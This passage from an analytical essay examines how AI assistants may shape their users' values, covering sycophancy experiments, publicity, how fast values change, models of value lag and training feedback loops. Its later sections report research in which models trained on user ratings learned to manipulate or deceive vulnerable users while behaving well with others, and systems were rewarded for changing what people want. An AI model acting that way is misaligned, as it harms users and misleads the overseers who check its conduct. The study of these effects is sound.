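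The participants also became more likely to say that it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. This is unusually close to a measurement of a circular standard, since people who used chatbots came to judge chatbot use more favorably. But personalization doesn't explain the change, because the two groups with personalized chatbots ended up slightly less approving of seeking advice from chatbots than the third group did.

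Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the shift might partly come from answering the same questions twice. People may also have expected worse advice than they got and corrected that belief. The effect on human relationships is harder to explain in these ways. In two of the three groups, people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot had the questionnaire, did not, possibly because a chatbot that repeats survey answers is a poor substitute for a friend.

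### An assistant that agrees

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. These results may not hold for newer models.

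The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more impartial one. Those who used the sycophantic one felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also trusted it more and thought its answers were better. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person or that person's point of view, which may explain the effect.

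A sycophantic assistant can entrench a value without persuading the user of anything new. Suppose a man prizes loyalty and is furious with his sister for lending money to his ex-wife. A friend might reply that helping someone feed her children isn't disloyal. He might reject this, but he would have to think about what loyalty requires. The assistant tells him that loyalty matters and that his hurt makes sense. After fifty such conversations he values loyalty as much as before, so a questionnaire would detect no change, even though he missed a chance in each one to reconsider what loyalty requires.

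If his sister uses the same assistant, it may tell her that compassion matters and that her brother is being unfair. Both become more confident in their opposing views, so researchers looking for a common slant among the assistant's users wouldn't find one.

Long-term evidence for this is limited. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

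But they spent as much time with other people as before, and they didn't become less humble about their opinions or significantly more certain of them than the neutral group. In a separate experiment, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other party more, which doesn't fit well with Cheng and colleagues' results. Three weeks of flattery evidently changes how people feel about their friends, but it isn't known whether years of it would harden their values.

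Users may not want protection from sycophantic chatbots. When 500 people tried all three versions, 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how far it swayed them.

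### The argument from publicity

According to the argument from publicity, AI lacks a safeguard that earlier media had. Anyone can quote a broadcast or a book and reply to it, and the people it misled may hear the reply. For example, a Brazilian priest who disliked what a soap opera implied about large families could say so on Sunday to people who had watched the same episode. A private conversation reaches only the person it influences, who often has trouble noticing what is wrong with it.

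Tailoring makes this worse. Suppose the message-reading assistant tells a nervous user that no employee will ever see his messages, and tells a lonely one how nice it is to know her so well. Neither remark looks sinister alone. Someone would have to compare thousands of conversations to see that the assistant says whatever each user will accept, and usually only the company can do that. A user who posts one conversation online may find that nobody else has had a similar one.

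The argument is strong, but AI conversations are less private than it implies. Users copy and share them, which is how the public learned about the moody behavior of Sydney, the Bing chatbot. People also bring AI into public political arguments, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note. Researchers can also present the same quarrel to a model a thousand times while posing as a thousand different people, which they could not do with a priest. Cheng and colleagues' test with the Reddit posts exposed publicly the kind of flattery that users receive in private.

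An assistant that has talked with someone for five years is much harder to test, because researchers can't easily invent a user with that much history. They would need real conversations, so they would have to read the private messages of the people they are trying to protect from the assistant. Users could volunteer their records, though the volunteers might not be typical.

Publicity also depends on people talking to each other. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Both effects were small, but they suggest how a conversation could stay private because the user never mentions it to anyone who might disagree.

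### Parents, priests and friends

Parents, priests, teachers and friends also shape people's values in private, and they know the person they are talking to. A Catholic confessor hears about a person's worst weaknesses, answers their excuses and is forbidden to repeat any of it. If private, tailored influence were objectionable in itself, confession would be too, and so would most of raising a child.

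A critic can reply that these people face other checks. The whole parish knows the priest and can see whether he is kind to his housekeeper. A friend who gives bad advice has to live with the results and may lose the friendship. An assistant loses nothing if the man never speaks to his sister again, and its company may gain a more devoted user.

These differences are real, but they concern whether anyone answers for the advice, not whether it is private or tailored, and a company could be made to answer for it. Private influence between humans also has a mixed record. Some priests and teachers have used privacy to abuse children, and churches and schools have introduced rules about being alone with them. So the precedent supports overseeing private influence more than leaving it alone.

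Deference isn't unique to AI either. Landes, Francis and Everett point out that many philosophers already find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because one's best friend, priest or ethics professor says so. If people defer to AI assistants in the same way, they make the same mistake that people already make with human advisers.

### Reasons chosen for one person

Tailoring can also be a form of respect, because it can show that someone has made the effort to learn what a person cares about. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking might mention the choir the patient sings in, instead of giving only the general warning that smoking kills.

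Whether tailoring is objectionable depends on whose purpose it serves. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 was told to use people's personal details "astutely" to win them over to a side researchers had assigned it. The doctor also tries to persuade, but for the patient's sake, and wouldn't mind explaining why the choir came up. Immanuel Kant suggested a similar test for politics, that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once they knew about it. The assistant that agreed with both the brother and the sister would do badly on this test, because its sympathy would be worth little to either of them once they learned what it had told the other.

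Landes, Francis and Everett's results pose a problem for this defence. If people follow advice just as readily when it comes without good reasons, a well-chosen reason may only make them feel that they are thinking for themselves when they are deferring. An adviser that respected its users would therefore have to get them to examine its reasons.

### An adviser that argues

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends personalized advisers of roughly this kind. Lang prefers them to advisers with a fixed creed, partly because a Calvinist or utilitarian chatbot would keep arguing for the same doctrine however much its user changed. A personalized adviser would model both who the user is and who they want to be, and try to bring the two closer together.

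Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks an AI adviser whether to eat the meat stew that a generous host has cooked. The adviser mentions her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that she doesn't hold them. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may really have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because the stew smells good. Insisting on her old values could obstruct a genuine change, but accepting whatever she says would make the adviser sycophantic. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

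Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what has changed and points out where the user's words and actions don't match, and she can challenge its claims. The adviser expects a fuller explanation for a sudden, large change than for a small one, but it can't overrule her.

An adviser that questions a person hardest when she changes suddenly could miss gradual changes. To notice those, it would have to compare her with who she was years ago, which it could do if it had kept records from that time.

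In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add that a moral adviser improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act well, not merely by telling them how. They also warn that people who rely on such machines could lose the skill of judging for themselves. The commercial obstacle may be greater. A company earns nothing by asking users whether they really want its product, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. Those who chose the one that challenged them tended to say it gave the most objective advice, so there is at least some demand for an adviser that disagrees with its users.

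### Where private influence goes wrong

Tailoring passes the test of a value's history when it finds a reason the person already considers good, but fails when it works through something they would have resisted had they noticed it, such as an appeal to loneliness. A long conversation can also fail if it contains more claims than anyone could think about, but a designer can prevent this with shorter answers and time to reflect.

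Sycophancy is harder to detect because the user has nothing to resist. His values easily pass the history test, and he would probably keep them after learning how the assistant works. Ammann's test of control detects it better, because someone who never hears a serious objection has little chance to redirect his own values. Whether or not Williams's principle applies to the company, the satisfaction of users it has flattered is poor evidence in the company's favour.

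Influence doesn't fail any of these tests just because it is private. The tests concern the person and whoever influences them, and a private conversation can be honest, gentle and easy to leave. But people often need an outsider to tell them that an influence has failed a test. The man who quarrelled with his sister, for example, could learn a lot by showing her the conversation.

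## The speed of change and the time to correct it

Print took centuries to reach most people in Europe, while ChatGPT gained more than a billion weekly users in under four years. Critics infer that people had time to correct how earlier media changed their values but will not have time with AI. When a medium spread slowly, people who remembered the old standard could object to the new one, and courts, publishers and regulators could work out rules. If an assistant changes everyone's idea of privacy within five years, the change may be complete before anyone has organised a response.

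### Adoption, value change and correction

The argument involves three speeds. The speed of adoption is how quickly people start using a medium. The speed of value change is how quickly the medium alters what they care about. The speed of correction is how quickly people notice the change, decide whether they want it and, if they don't, reverse it. Adoption figures measure only the first, though critics often quote them as if they measured all three. People can adopt a technology quickly without changing their values, as most presumably did with the microwave oven.

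The objection requires value change to outrun correction. Suppose an assistant lowers the importance people give to privacy by v points a year on a 100-point scale. Nobody notices until it has fallen by d points, and people then need T years to agree on a remedy and apply it. By that time the total fall is

$$D = d + vT$$

Suppose also that after a fall of 30 points too few people care about privacy to support any remedy. If people notice the fall after 6 points and need four years to act, they will act in time only if the fall is slower than 6 points a year. At 2 points a year, they act after a fall of 14 points. At 10 points a year, the fall has reached 46 points by the time they can act, and hardly anyone wants the remedy.

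A critic has to show how fast values are changing and how long correction takes. The fast adoption of AI doesn't establish either, though it makes both questions more urgent.

### How long earlier safeguards took

Safeguards for older media often came very late, as these examples show.

| Medium and starting date | Later safeguard | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Printing in England, 1476 | Copyright for authors, 1710 | 234 |
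| Printing in England, 1476 | Truth as a defence to criminal libel, 1843 | 367 |
| Scientific journals, 1665 | Written referees' reports at the Royal Society, 1832 | 167 |
| American radio stations, 1920 | Federal commission to license them, 1927 | 7 |
| American commercial television, 1941 | Ban on rigged quiz shows, 1960 | 19 |
| World Wide Web, 1991 | European data protection rules in force, 2018 | 27 |

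Cruder controls sometimes came sooner. English governments licensed printers long before Parliament protected authors, for example, and did so mainly to protect themselves.

The dates for print don't fit the critics' account very well. Nobody alive in 1710 remembered England before printing, so the people who could compare the old standard with the new one had died long before the institutions formed. Slow change can also be harder to notice. If each generation cares slightly less about learning poems by heart than its parents did, nobody lives through a loss large enough to complain about.

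By contrast, almost every adult can remember life before chatbots. That helps only if they still care about what they remember. Someone may remember writing their own birthday messages but no longer see why it mattered.

Broadcasting fits the critics' account better, and some corrections to it came quickly. In the 1950s, producers of American quiz shows secretly gave favoured contestants the answers. The scandal became public in 1958 and 1959, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1960. Lawmakers have also reacted quickly to AI. The European Union's ban on certain manipulative AI systems took effect in February 2025, little more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

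These rules deal mostly with theft, falsehood and fraud, and none of them prevents a medium from changing values. They make it easier for people to judge a medium but don't give them more time to do it.

### How fast AI has spread

Generative AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it by late 2024. The figure had reached 62% by May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). Anthropic (2025) estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two.

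Some comparisons exaggerate how much faster AI has spread than earlier technologies. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 80% of students at one elite American college were using generative AI in under two years. The internet took about 15 years to reach 80% of working-age Americans. But students take up most things early, and the rest of the population has been slower to adopt AI.

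Television is a harder comparison for the critics, because if fast adoption were enough to prevent correction, television should have prevented it too. The share of American homes with a set rose from 9% in 1950 to about 56% in 1954, roughly as fast as AI has spread. Families at the time watched for several hours a day, while only about a quarter of American AI users use it daily.

### Models that change before researchers report

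Television sets lasted for years, but AI developers replace their models quickly. New model families usually appear six to nine months apart, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that a third of the papers using that model appeared after its retirement.

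People may learn what an assistant does only after its developer has replaced it, which could slow correction. The best figures come from medicine, where the average study in early 2023 appeared about four months after the release of the newest model it named. By mid-2026 the gap had grown to 18 months, and the typical randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old.

However, Bin Tareaf and colleagues don't think the length of trials was the main reason they were out of date. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still in development were about as current as other studies of them, though there were only 22 such trials. Medical researchers could therefore shorten the delay by choosing newer models. Researchers who study values have less room to do this, because a study of the effects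 of using an assistant for five years has to last five years.

An old result may still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, cautions that a finding's durability can't be judged from the model's age alone. If successive assistants all lead people to give more weight to ambition, research on a retired one is still a reason for caution about its replacement.

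Frequent updates also make some corrections faster. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering and withdrew it within a week. A publisher could not recall a bad book from every reader that quickly. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo whatever values people have picked up from it.

### Whether values have changed faster since 2022

To show that AI has accelerated changes in values, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before they used AI and continuing for years. They would also need to compare these people with similar people who used it less. The evidence so far falls well short of this.

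*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) provides a useful baseline from before chatbots. It uses surveys in which the same Americans were interviewed three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Three interviews help to distinguish lasting changes from passing ones. Someone who changes her mind for good after the first interview should give similar answers in the second and third, while someone who was just in a bad mood at the second should return to her first answer in the third.

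Vaisey and Kiley analysed 536 sets of answers. In 71%, the pattern fitted people with settled views who sometimes depart from them temporarily. Lasting change was the better explanation in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The lasting changes they could detect seemed mostly to follow major public events.

Other researchers give more weight to adult experience. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites longer surveys in which people's attitudes and values changed after important life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 survey questions in five countries and concludes that such change is common but generally small. If adults' values normally change this little, researchers who follow AI users for long enough should be able to detect a large acceleration.

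Polls have recorded a few abrupt changes in moral views. According to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, the share of Americans who consider a behaviour morally acceptable fell by 6 to 9 percentage points for five of 20 behaviours between May 2025 and May 2026. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58%.

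These are large changes for one year, but Gallup (2026) interviewed a new sample of 1,001 people, not the same people as the year before. The poll's margin of error was 4 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is nearly 6. Some changes also reverse within a year. The share of Americans who thought moral values were getting worse fell from 81% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, then rose to 80% in 2026.

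Longer trends don't suggest an AI effect either. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 points a year from 1996 to 2022, when it reached 71%. It has since fallen to 65%, or about 1.5 points a year, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The decline has been no faster than the rise. Most of it was among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% to 37%, while Democrats' support stayed at 87%. Gallup connects the drop with conservative leaders' opposition to diversity programmes. The pollster Frank Newport admits in Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* that researchers don't fully understand why groups of Americans change their minds on such questions.

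The clearest changes since 2022 are in wording. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that words typical of ChatGPT have spread even in unscripted podcasts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examines such podcasts because people speaking spontaneously are unlikely to be reading AI text aloud.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying values. It covers millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberals posted more liberal comments and conservatives more conservative ones, but both groups became less hostile. The increase in extremity was concentrated among occasional commenters, whose writing showed more signs of AI help, so it may reflect what ChatGPT wrote for them instead of what they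 believed.

Hostility also declined in comments that people seemed to have written themselves. That could reflect a real change in how people think they should argue, although nobody can tell for certain which comments people wrote.

Experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change, but they have been short. Teng and colleagues contrast the two-week effect of their persuasive chatbot with earlier findings that people who conform to others usually revert within about three days. They call for studies lasting months or years. So far, there is good evidence that AI has spread quickly and changed how people write, but hardly any that people's values have changed faster since 2022.

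### The worry that values will change too slowly

Other researchers fear that AI will keep values from changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that models may reinforce people's existing beliefs, including false ones, until a whole population settles on them. It reports sudden, lasting drops in the variety of people's messages to chatbots after new GPT versions came out. But the new versions may also have attracted different users or tasks, and messages such as requests for spreadsheet help reveal little about anyone's values.

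Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model this worry mathematically. Besides the user's values V and the assistant's estimate M, their model includes an environment E, meaning the values that would serve the user best in present circumstances. The full model has 60 dimensions, but one is enough to show how it works. Suppose E is the best weight to give privacy, and it rises every year because thieves keep finding new uses for personal information.

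The equations are

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M)$$

As before, α is the assistant's influence and λ is its learning speed. The new term, w, is how fast the user learns from experience, which pulls V toward E.

If E rises at a steady speed v, then V and M eventually rise at that speed too, each some distance behind. For M to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant trails its user by

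$$V-M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

For V to keep up, the pull of experience must supply the speed v and also cancel the assistant's backward pull, which is αv/λ. Therefore w(E − V) = v + αv/λ, and the user and the assistant trail the environment by

$$E-V = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v, \qquad E-M = \frac{\alpha+\lambda+w}{\lambda w}\,v$$

Tomašev and colleagues use default values of 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w. With these values, the user's lag is 40 times the speed of the environment, and the assistant's is 50 times. Without AI influence, the user's lag would be 20 times that speed. So if the best weight for privacy rises by 0.002 at each step, the user is 0.08 behind instead of 0.04. A faster-learning assistant adds less lag. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the user's lag to 24 times the speed of the environment.

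The gap between user and assistant, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. An assistant with a strong influence therefore fits its user as well as one with a weak influence, so a poor fit won't warn the user that the influence is strong. The model also assumes that people use an assistant more when it fits them well, even if both have fallen behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and sycophancy makes it worse by hiding any remaining gap.

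They then let institutions respond to what people value. In this version, E moves under pressure from outside events but also drifts toward the average user's values at a rate r. If outside events alone would move it at speed v₀, its actual speed becomes

$$v = \frac{v_0}{1+\frac{r}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

If r equals w, E moves at half its outside speed when AI has no influence and at a third of that speed when AI has the default influence. When assistants hold people back, those people hold back their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

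### Sudden shocks and adaptive alignment

Circumstances can also change abruptly, for example through a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis. To simulate this, Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility here depends on how well values fit the environment. The stronger the assistant's influence, the longer recovery took, and it slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

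Another simulation compared two populations over the 120 steps after a shock of 1.5. With α at 0.1, people's values fitted the new circumstances badly at first but recovered quickly. With α at 0.5, people remained far from the new optimum and kept using their assistants heavily.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in their basic model the effects of a single shock always fade, so the second population, which they describe as trapped, is not trapped permanently. With their default learning rates, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 steps when α is 0.1 and every 89 steps when it is 0.5. How much this long delay matters depends on the duration of a step, and nobody has matched the steps to real time.

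Their proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's influence varies:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = -\eta\,\alpha\,(V-E)^2 + \kappa(\alpha_0-\alpha)$$

When the user is far from E, the first term weakens the assistant's influence at a rate set by η. Once the user has caught up, the second term restores that influence to its normal level, α₀, at a rate set by κ. In the simulation, adjusting the influence was not enough, because the assistant's model of the user was still out of date and the assistant pulled them back when its influence returned. Tomašev and colleagues reduced this relapse by also making the assistant learn faster while the gap was large.

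An assistant could do this only if it could estimate how far its user's values were from the best ones. Tomašev and colleagues accept that designers would need indirect signals, which could easily mislead. For example, a woman who refuses to inform on her neighbours may be miserable because everyone else has agreed to do it. If her assistant took her misery as a sign that her values were out of date, it would stop supporting those values just when she needed support.

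### What the model builds in

The informer example exposes a more basic problem with the model, which assumes that circumstances determine a best set of values and that people do better by moving toward it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society may instead move in a harmful direction, such as toward weaker human rights, and that an assistant anchored in the past could then protect people. In that case, a lag of 40 would be better than a lag of 20. When institutions respond to users, E is also partly a product of the values it is used to judge, which makes it a circular standard.

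The backward pull in the model's results also follows from how the model is set up. M is a running average of what the user has valued, and in the basic version the assistant can influence the user only by pulling V toward M, so it cannot suggest a value the user never held. If the environment keeps moving in one direction, such an assistant must slow its user down, whatever positive numbers go into the equations.

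Real assistants may behave differently. Rahman and colleagues found that three chatbots briefly moved people in much the same direction, toward achievement and power, rather than back toward each person's past. Tomašev and colleagues consider an assistant that also follows its developer's fixed values, which pulls all its users toward the same point. If that point lay ahead of a user on the path E was taking, the assistant could make that user's values change faster. The basic model is therefore a good warning about assistants that rely on old information, but it can't show whether AI makes values change too slowly overall.

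It also leaves out births and deaths. If Vaisey and Kiley are right that most adults have settled views, much of the change in a society may come from young people replacing old ones. An assistant's effect on children could then matter more than how strongly it reinforces a 50-year-old's existing opinions.

### Whether there is a right pace

Critics who complain in general both that AI changes values too fast and that it keeps them too much the same need a view of the right pace of change. Without one, they could object to any result. The right pace is hard to specify without also deciding which values are right. For example, abolitionists thought attitudes to slavery changed far too slowly, while slaveholders thought they changed far too fast.

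It can be consistent to complain that an assistant changes some values too quickly and holds others in place. It might weaken people's concern for privacy within a few years while keeping their ideas about marriage as they were when they started using it. In both cases, people might be unable to adjust the pace themselves. Ammann's test of control is whether people could have slowed, stopped or redirected a change. People do badly on this test if their values shift before they notice, or if their assistant keeps steering them back to the values they held at 25. Neither complaint then requires that one speed be correct for everyone.

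Objecting to the speed of change is still different from objecting to the loop itself. Suppose the message-reading assistant changed people's idea of privacy over 60 years instead of five, while they argued about it, tried alternatives and could easily have turned back. The assistant would still have helped shape the standard people judged it by. A critic who would accept this slower change was objecting to the lack of time for correction, while one who would still object needs a reason other than speed.

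The same pace of change might therefore be dangerous in a country that takes ten years to respond and manageable in one that surveys its citizens every year and has a regulator that acts quickly. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to researchers. Someone who suspected in 2031 that assistants had changed how people think about privacy could then test the 2026 version alongside the new one, instead of relying on people's memories of it.

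## AI systems trained on values they have influenced

Developers train each new AI system partly on people's judgments of earlier ones. If an earlier system influenced those judgments, that influence carries over into the new one. This feedback loop is the critics' strongest candidate for a difference in kind, because they could object to it even if a system had few users and changed their values slowly and in public.

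### The training circle

The message-reading assistant could go through the circle in four steps:

1. The first version reads people's messages, and its users get used to this. Some of them also work as raters for the company.
2. The company collects ratings, conversations and survey answers. Raters now praise a draft for mentioning a friend's divorce, which would once have horrified them.
3. The company trains a second version on this material, and it uses private messages more freely.
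4. Users rate the second version above the first, and the company reports an improvement.

Nobody lies at any step, and the second version may fit its users better. But some of that fit comes from how the first version changed them, and no one can tell from the rating how much.

Meta has described a working version of steps 2 to 4. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. After the public launch, researchers selected conversations from user traffic, and annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The researchers then trained scoring models on the rankings and used the scores to train the next version. They also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would give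 a thumbs up or reply within ten minutes.

Seven of the eight publicly released models increased engagement in week-long comparisons between random groups of users, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Because the groups used the models in the same week, the gains can't be due only to users growing fonder of AI characters. But earlier versions may have partly shaped both groups' idea of an engaging reply. Nie and colleagues did not measure anyone's values, so the case doesn't establish step 1.

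Influence can also enter through text. Röttger and colleagues found that people rarely edit what a model writes for them. If someone sends an AI-written statement of their opinion to a public consultation, a developer who later collects it gets an opinion that a person has endorsed but a model has worded. Even asking people what they want can change their answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research on how question wording and order affect people's answers, and conclude that measuring a preference helps to form it.

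### When changing the judge pays

If a developer rewards a system for people's later approval, the system can get the reward by giving them what they want or by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how easily changing what people want can bring the system more reward.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next round, and doing nothing turns him back. The two Bobs score the system's actions differently:

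| Who is judging | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system's reward in each round is the score Bob gives at the time. Over H rounds, leaving him alone earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 in the first round and earns 100 in each later one, so the total is

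$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Over two rounds, leaving Bob alone gives a total of 20, and influencing him gives 0. Over three rounds, leaving him alone gives 30 and influencing him gives 100. Over ten, the totals are 100 and 800. A system trained to maximise the total over three or ten rounds would therefore convert Bob, even though he would hate the first step.

Relying on Bob's final verdict is worse. After a single round, the converted Bob scores his conversion at 100, while the unconverted Bob scores being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, since raters judge answers after reading them. The resemblance is loose, because a rater who compares two short answers has little time to change as much as Bob does.

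Developers might instead rely only on Bob's first judgment, which protects him if they ask early enough. But if he already believes conspiracy theories when they ask, the system will keep him believing them and pull him back if he recovers. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will request more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energetic she is glad of it and wants more. Most people find this much less troubling than Bob's case, although in both cases the system produces the approval it receives. Bob's case must therefore be so bad because of something the numbers don't capture, such as the falsehood of what he comes to believe. The example gives no reason to think that the loop counts slightly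 against both systems and that Diana's better health outweighs it, though a critic could still say so.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a developer might use. Each could encourage bad influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system at all. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the system would therefore do nothing.

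### Having influence and being rewarded for it

Carroll and colleagues define a system as having influence if people's values develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. A system has an incentive to influence people if every way of getting the best score involves doing so. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment influenced people's priorities, but nothing in the experiment rewarded the chatbots for it.

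An incentive can also exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. They call the incentive to make users more predictable hidden if the training method would not lead the system to act on it, for example because training never connects a recommendation with its later effects on users.

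They tested this with a simple game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the program half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A program trained to consider only the present should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained populations of copies, regularly replacing the worst fifth of each population with copies of the best. Programs that happened to cooperate scored better and spread, so many populations learned to cooperate even though the scoring had not changed.

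The same kind of selection made a simulated news recommender more accurate, and its readers' interests changed sooner and further. Krueger and colleagues had programmed those readers to grow more interested in whatever the recommender put first, so the experiment can't show how strongly real readers would react. But a company that tests several assistants and keeps whichever has the most loyal users after a year is also selecting over a long period. It could end up with one that makes people dependent, even if nobody wanted that. In tests lasting a week, like Meta's, slow influence is less likely to affect which version is kept.

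*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a few dozen ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

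Real ratings can also reward influence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher than that of less flattering ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings that users gave Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted value judgment or acted in a distorted way, but they were still above average when a conversation had distorted a user's beliefs about reality. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. Regret does seem to lower the ratings of harmful conversations in some cases, though perhaps only when people notice that something has gone wrong.

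Removing a system's incentive to change people is different from rewarding it for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer removing the incentive, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### When people and a model meet

A system with no incentive to influence anyone can still end up agreeing with people because they moved toward it. The earlier equations for one user and an assistant can also describe a population and successive versions of a model. Let h be the weight people give to privacy and m the weight in the model's behaviour, with a and b as the fractions of the gap that people and the model close in each round:

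$$h_{t+1} = h_t + a(m_t-h_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + b(h_t-m_t)$$

Multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them. The changes cancel, so bh + am always keeps its starting value. The gap between people and the model is multiplied by 1 − a − b each round, and it disappears as long as a + b is between 0 and 2. They therefore meet at

$$\frac{b\,h_0 + a\,m_0}{a+b}$$

where h₀ and m₀ are the starting values. Suppose people start at 70, the model starts at 30, and a is 0.1.

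| How far the model moves toward people each round (b) | Where they meet | How far people have moved | How far the model has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 4 | 36 |

The first row describes a broadcaster who influences an audience but is not influenced by it, and the audience ends up with exactly the values the broadcaster started with. As b rises, people keep more of their original values. Training on human feedback therefore reduces the builder's influence on people's values, even when the builder's earlier models have shaped that feedback. Someone who objects to two-way influence should explain why one-way influence is better.

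All four rows end in complete agreement, so a survey asking people whether the model shared their values would give the same result for each. A critic can add that a broadcaster that ignores its audience is at least easy to recognise. In the second row, the company can truthfully say that it has moved toward its users, though its users have moved just as far toward it. Researchers would need a record of users' original values to detect that shift.

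### Whether anything holds the loop steady

In that example, only the model changes people's values, so the first version has a permanent effect. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that this effect can disappear if people's responses also depend on something the model doesn't affect.

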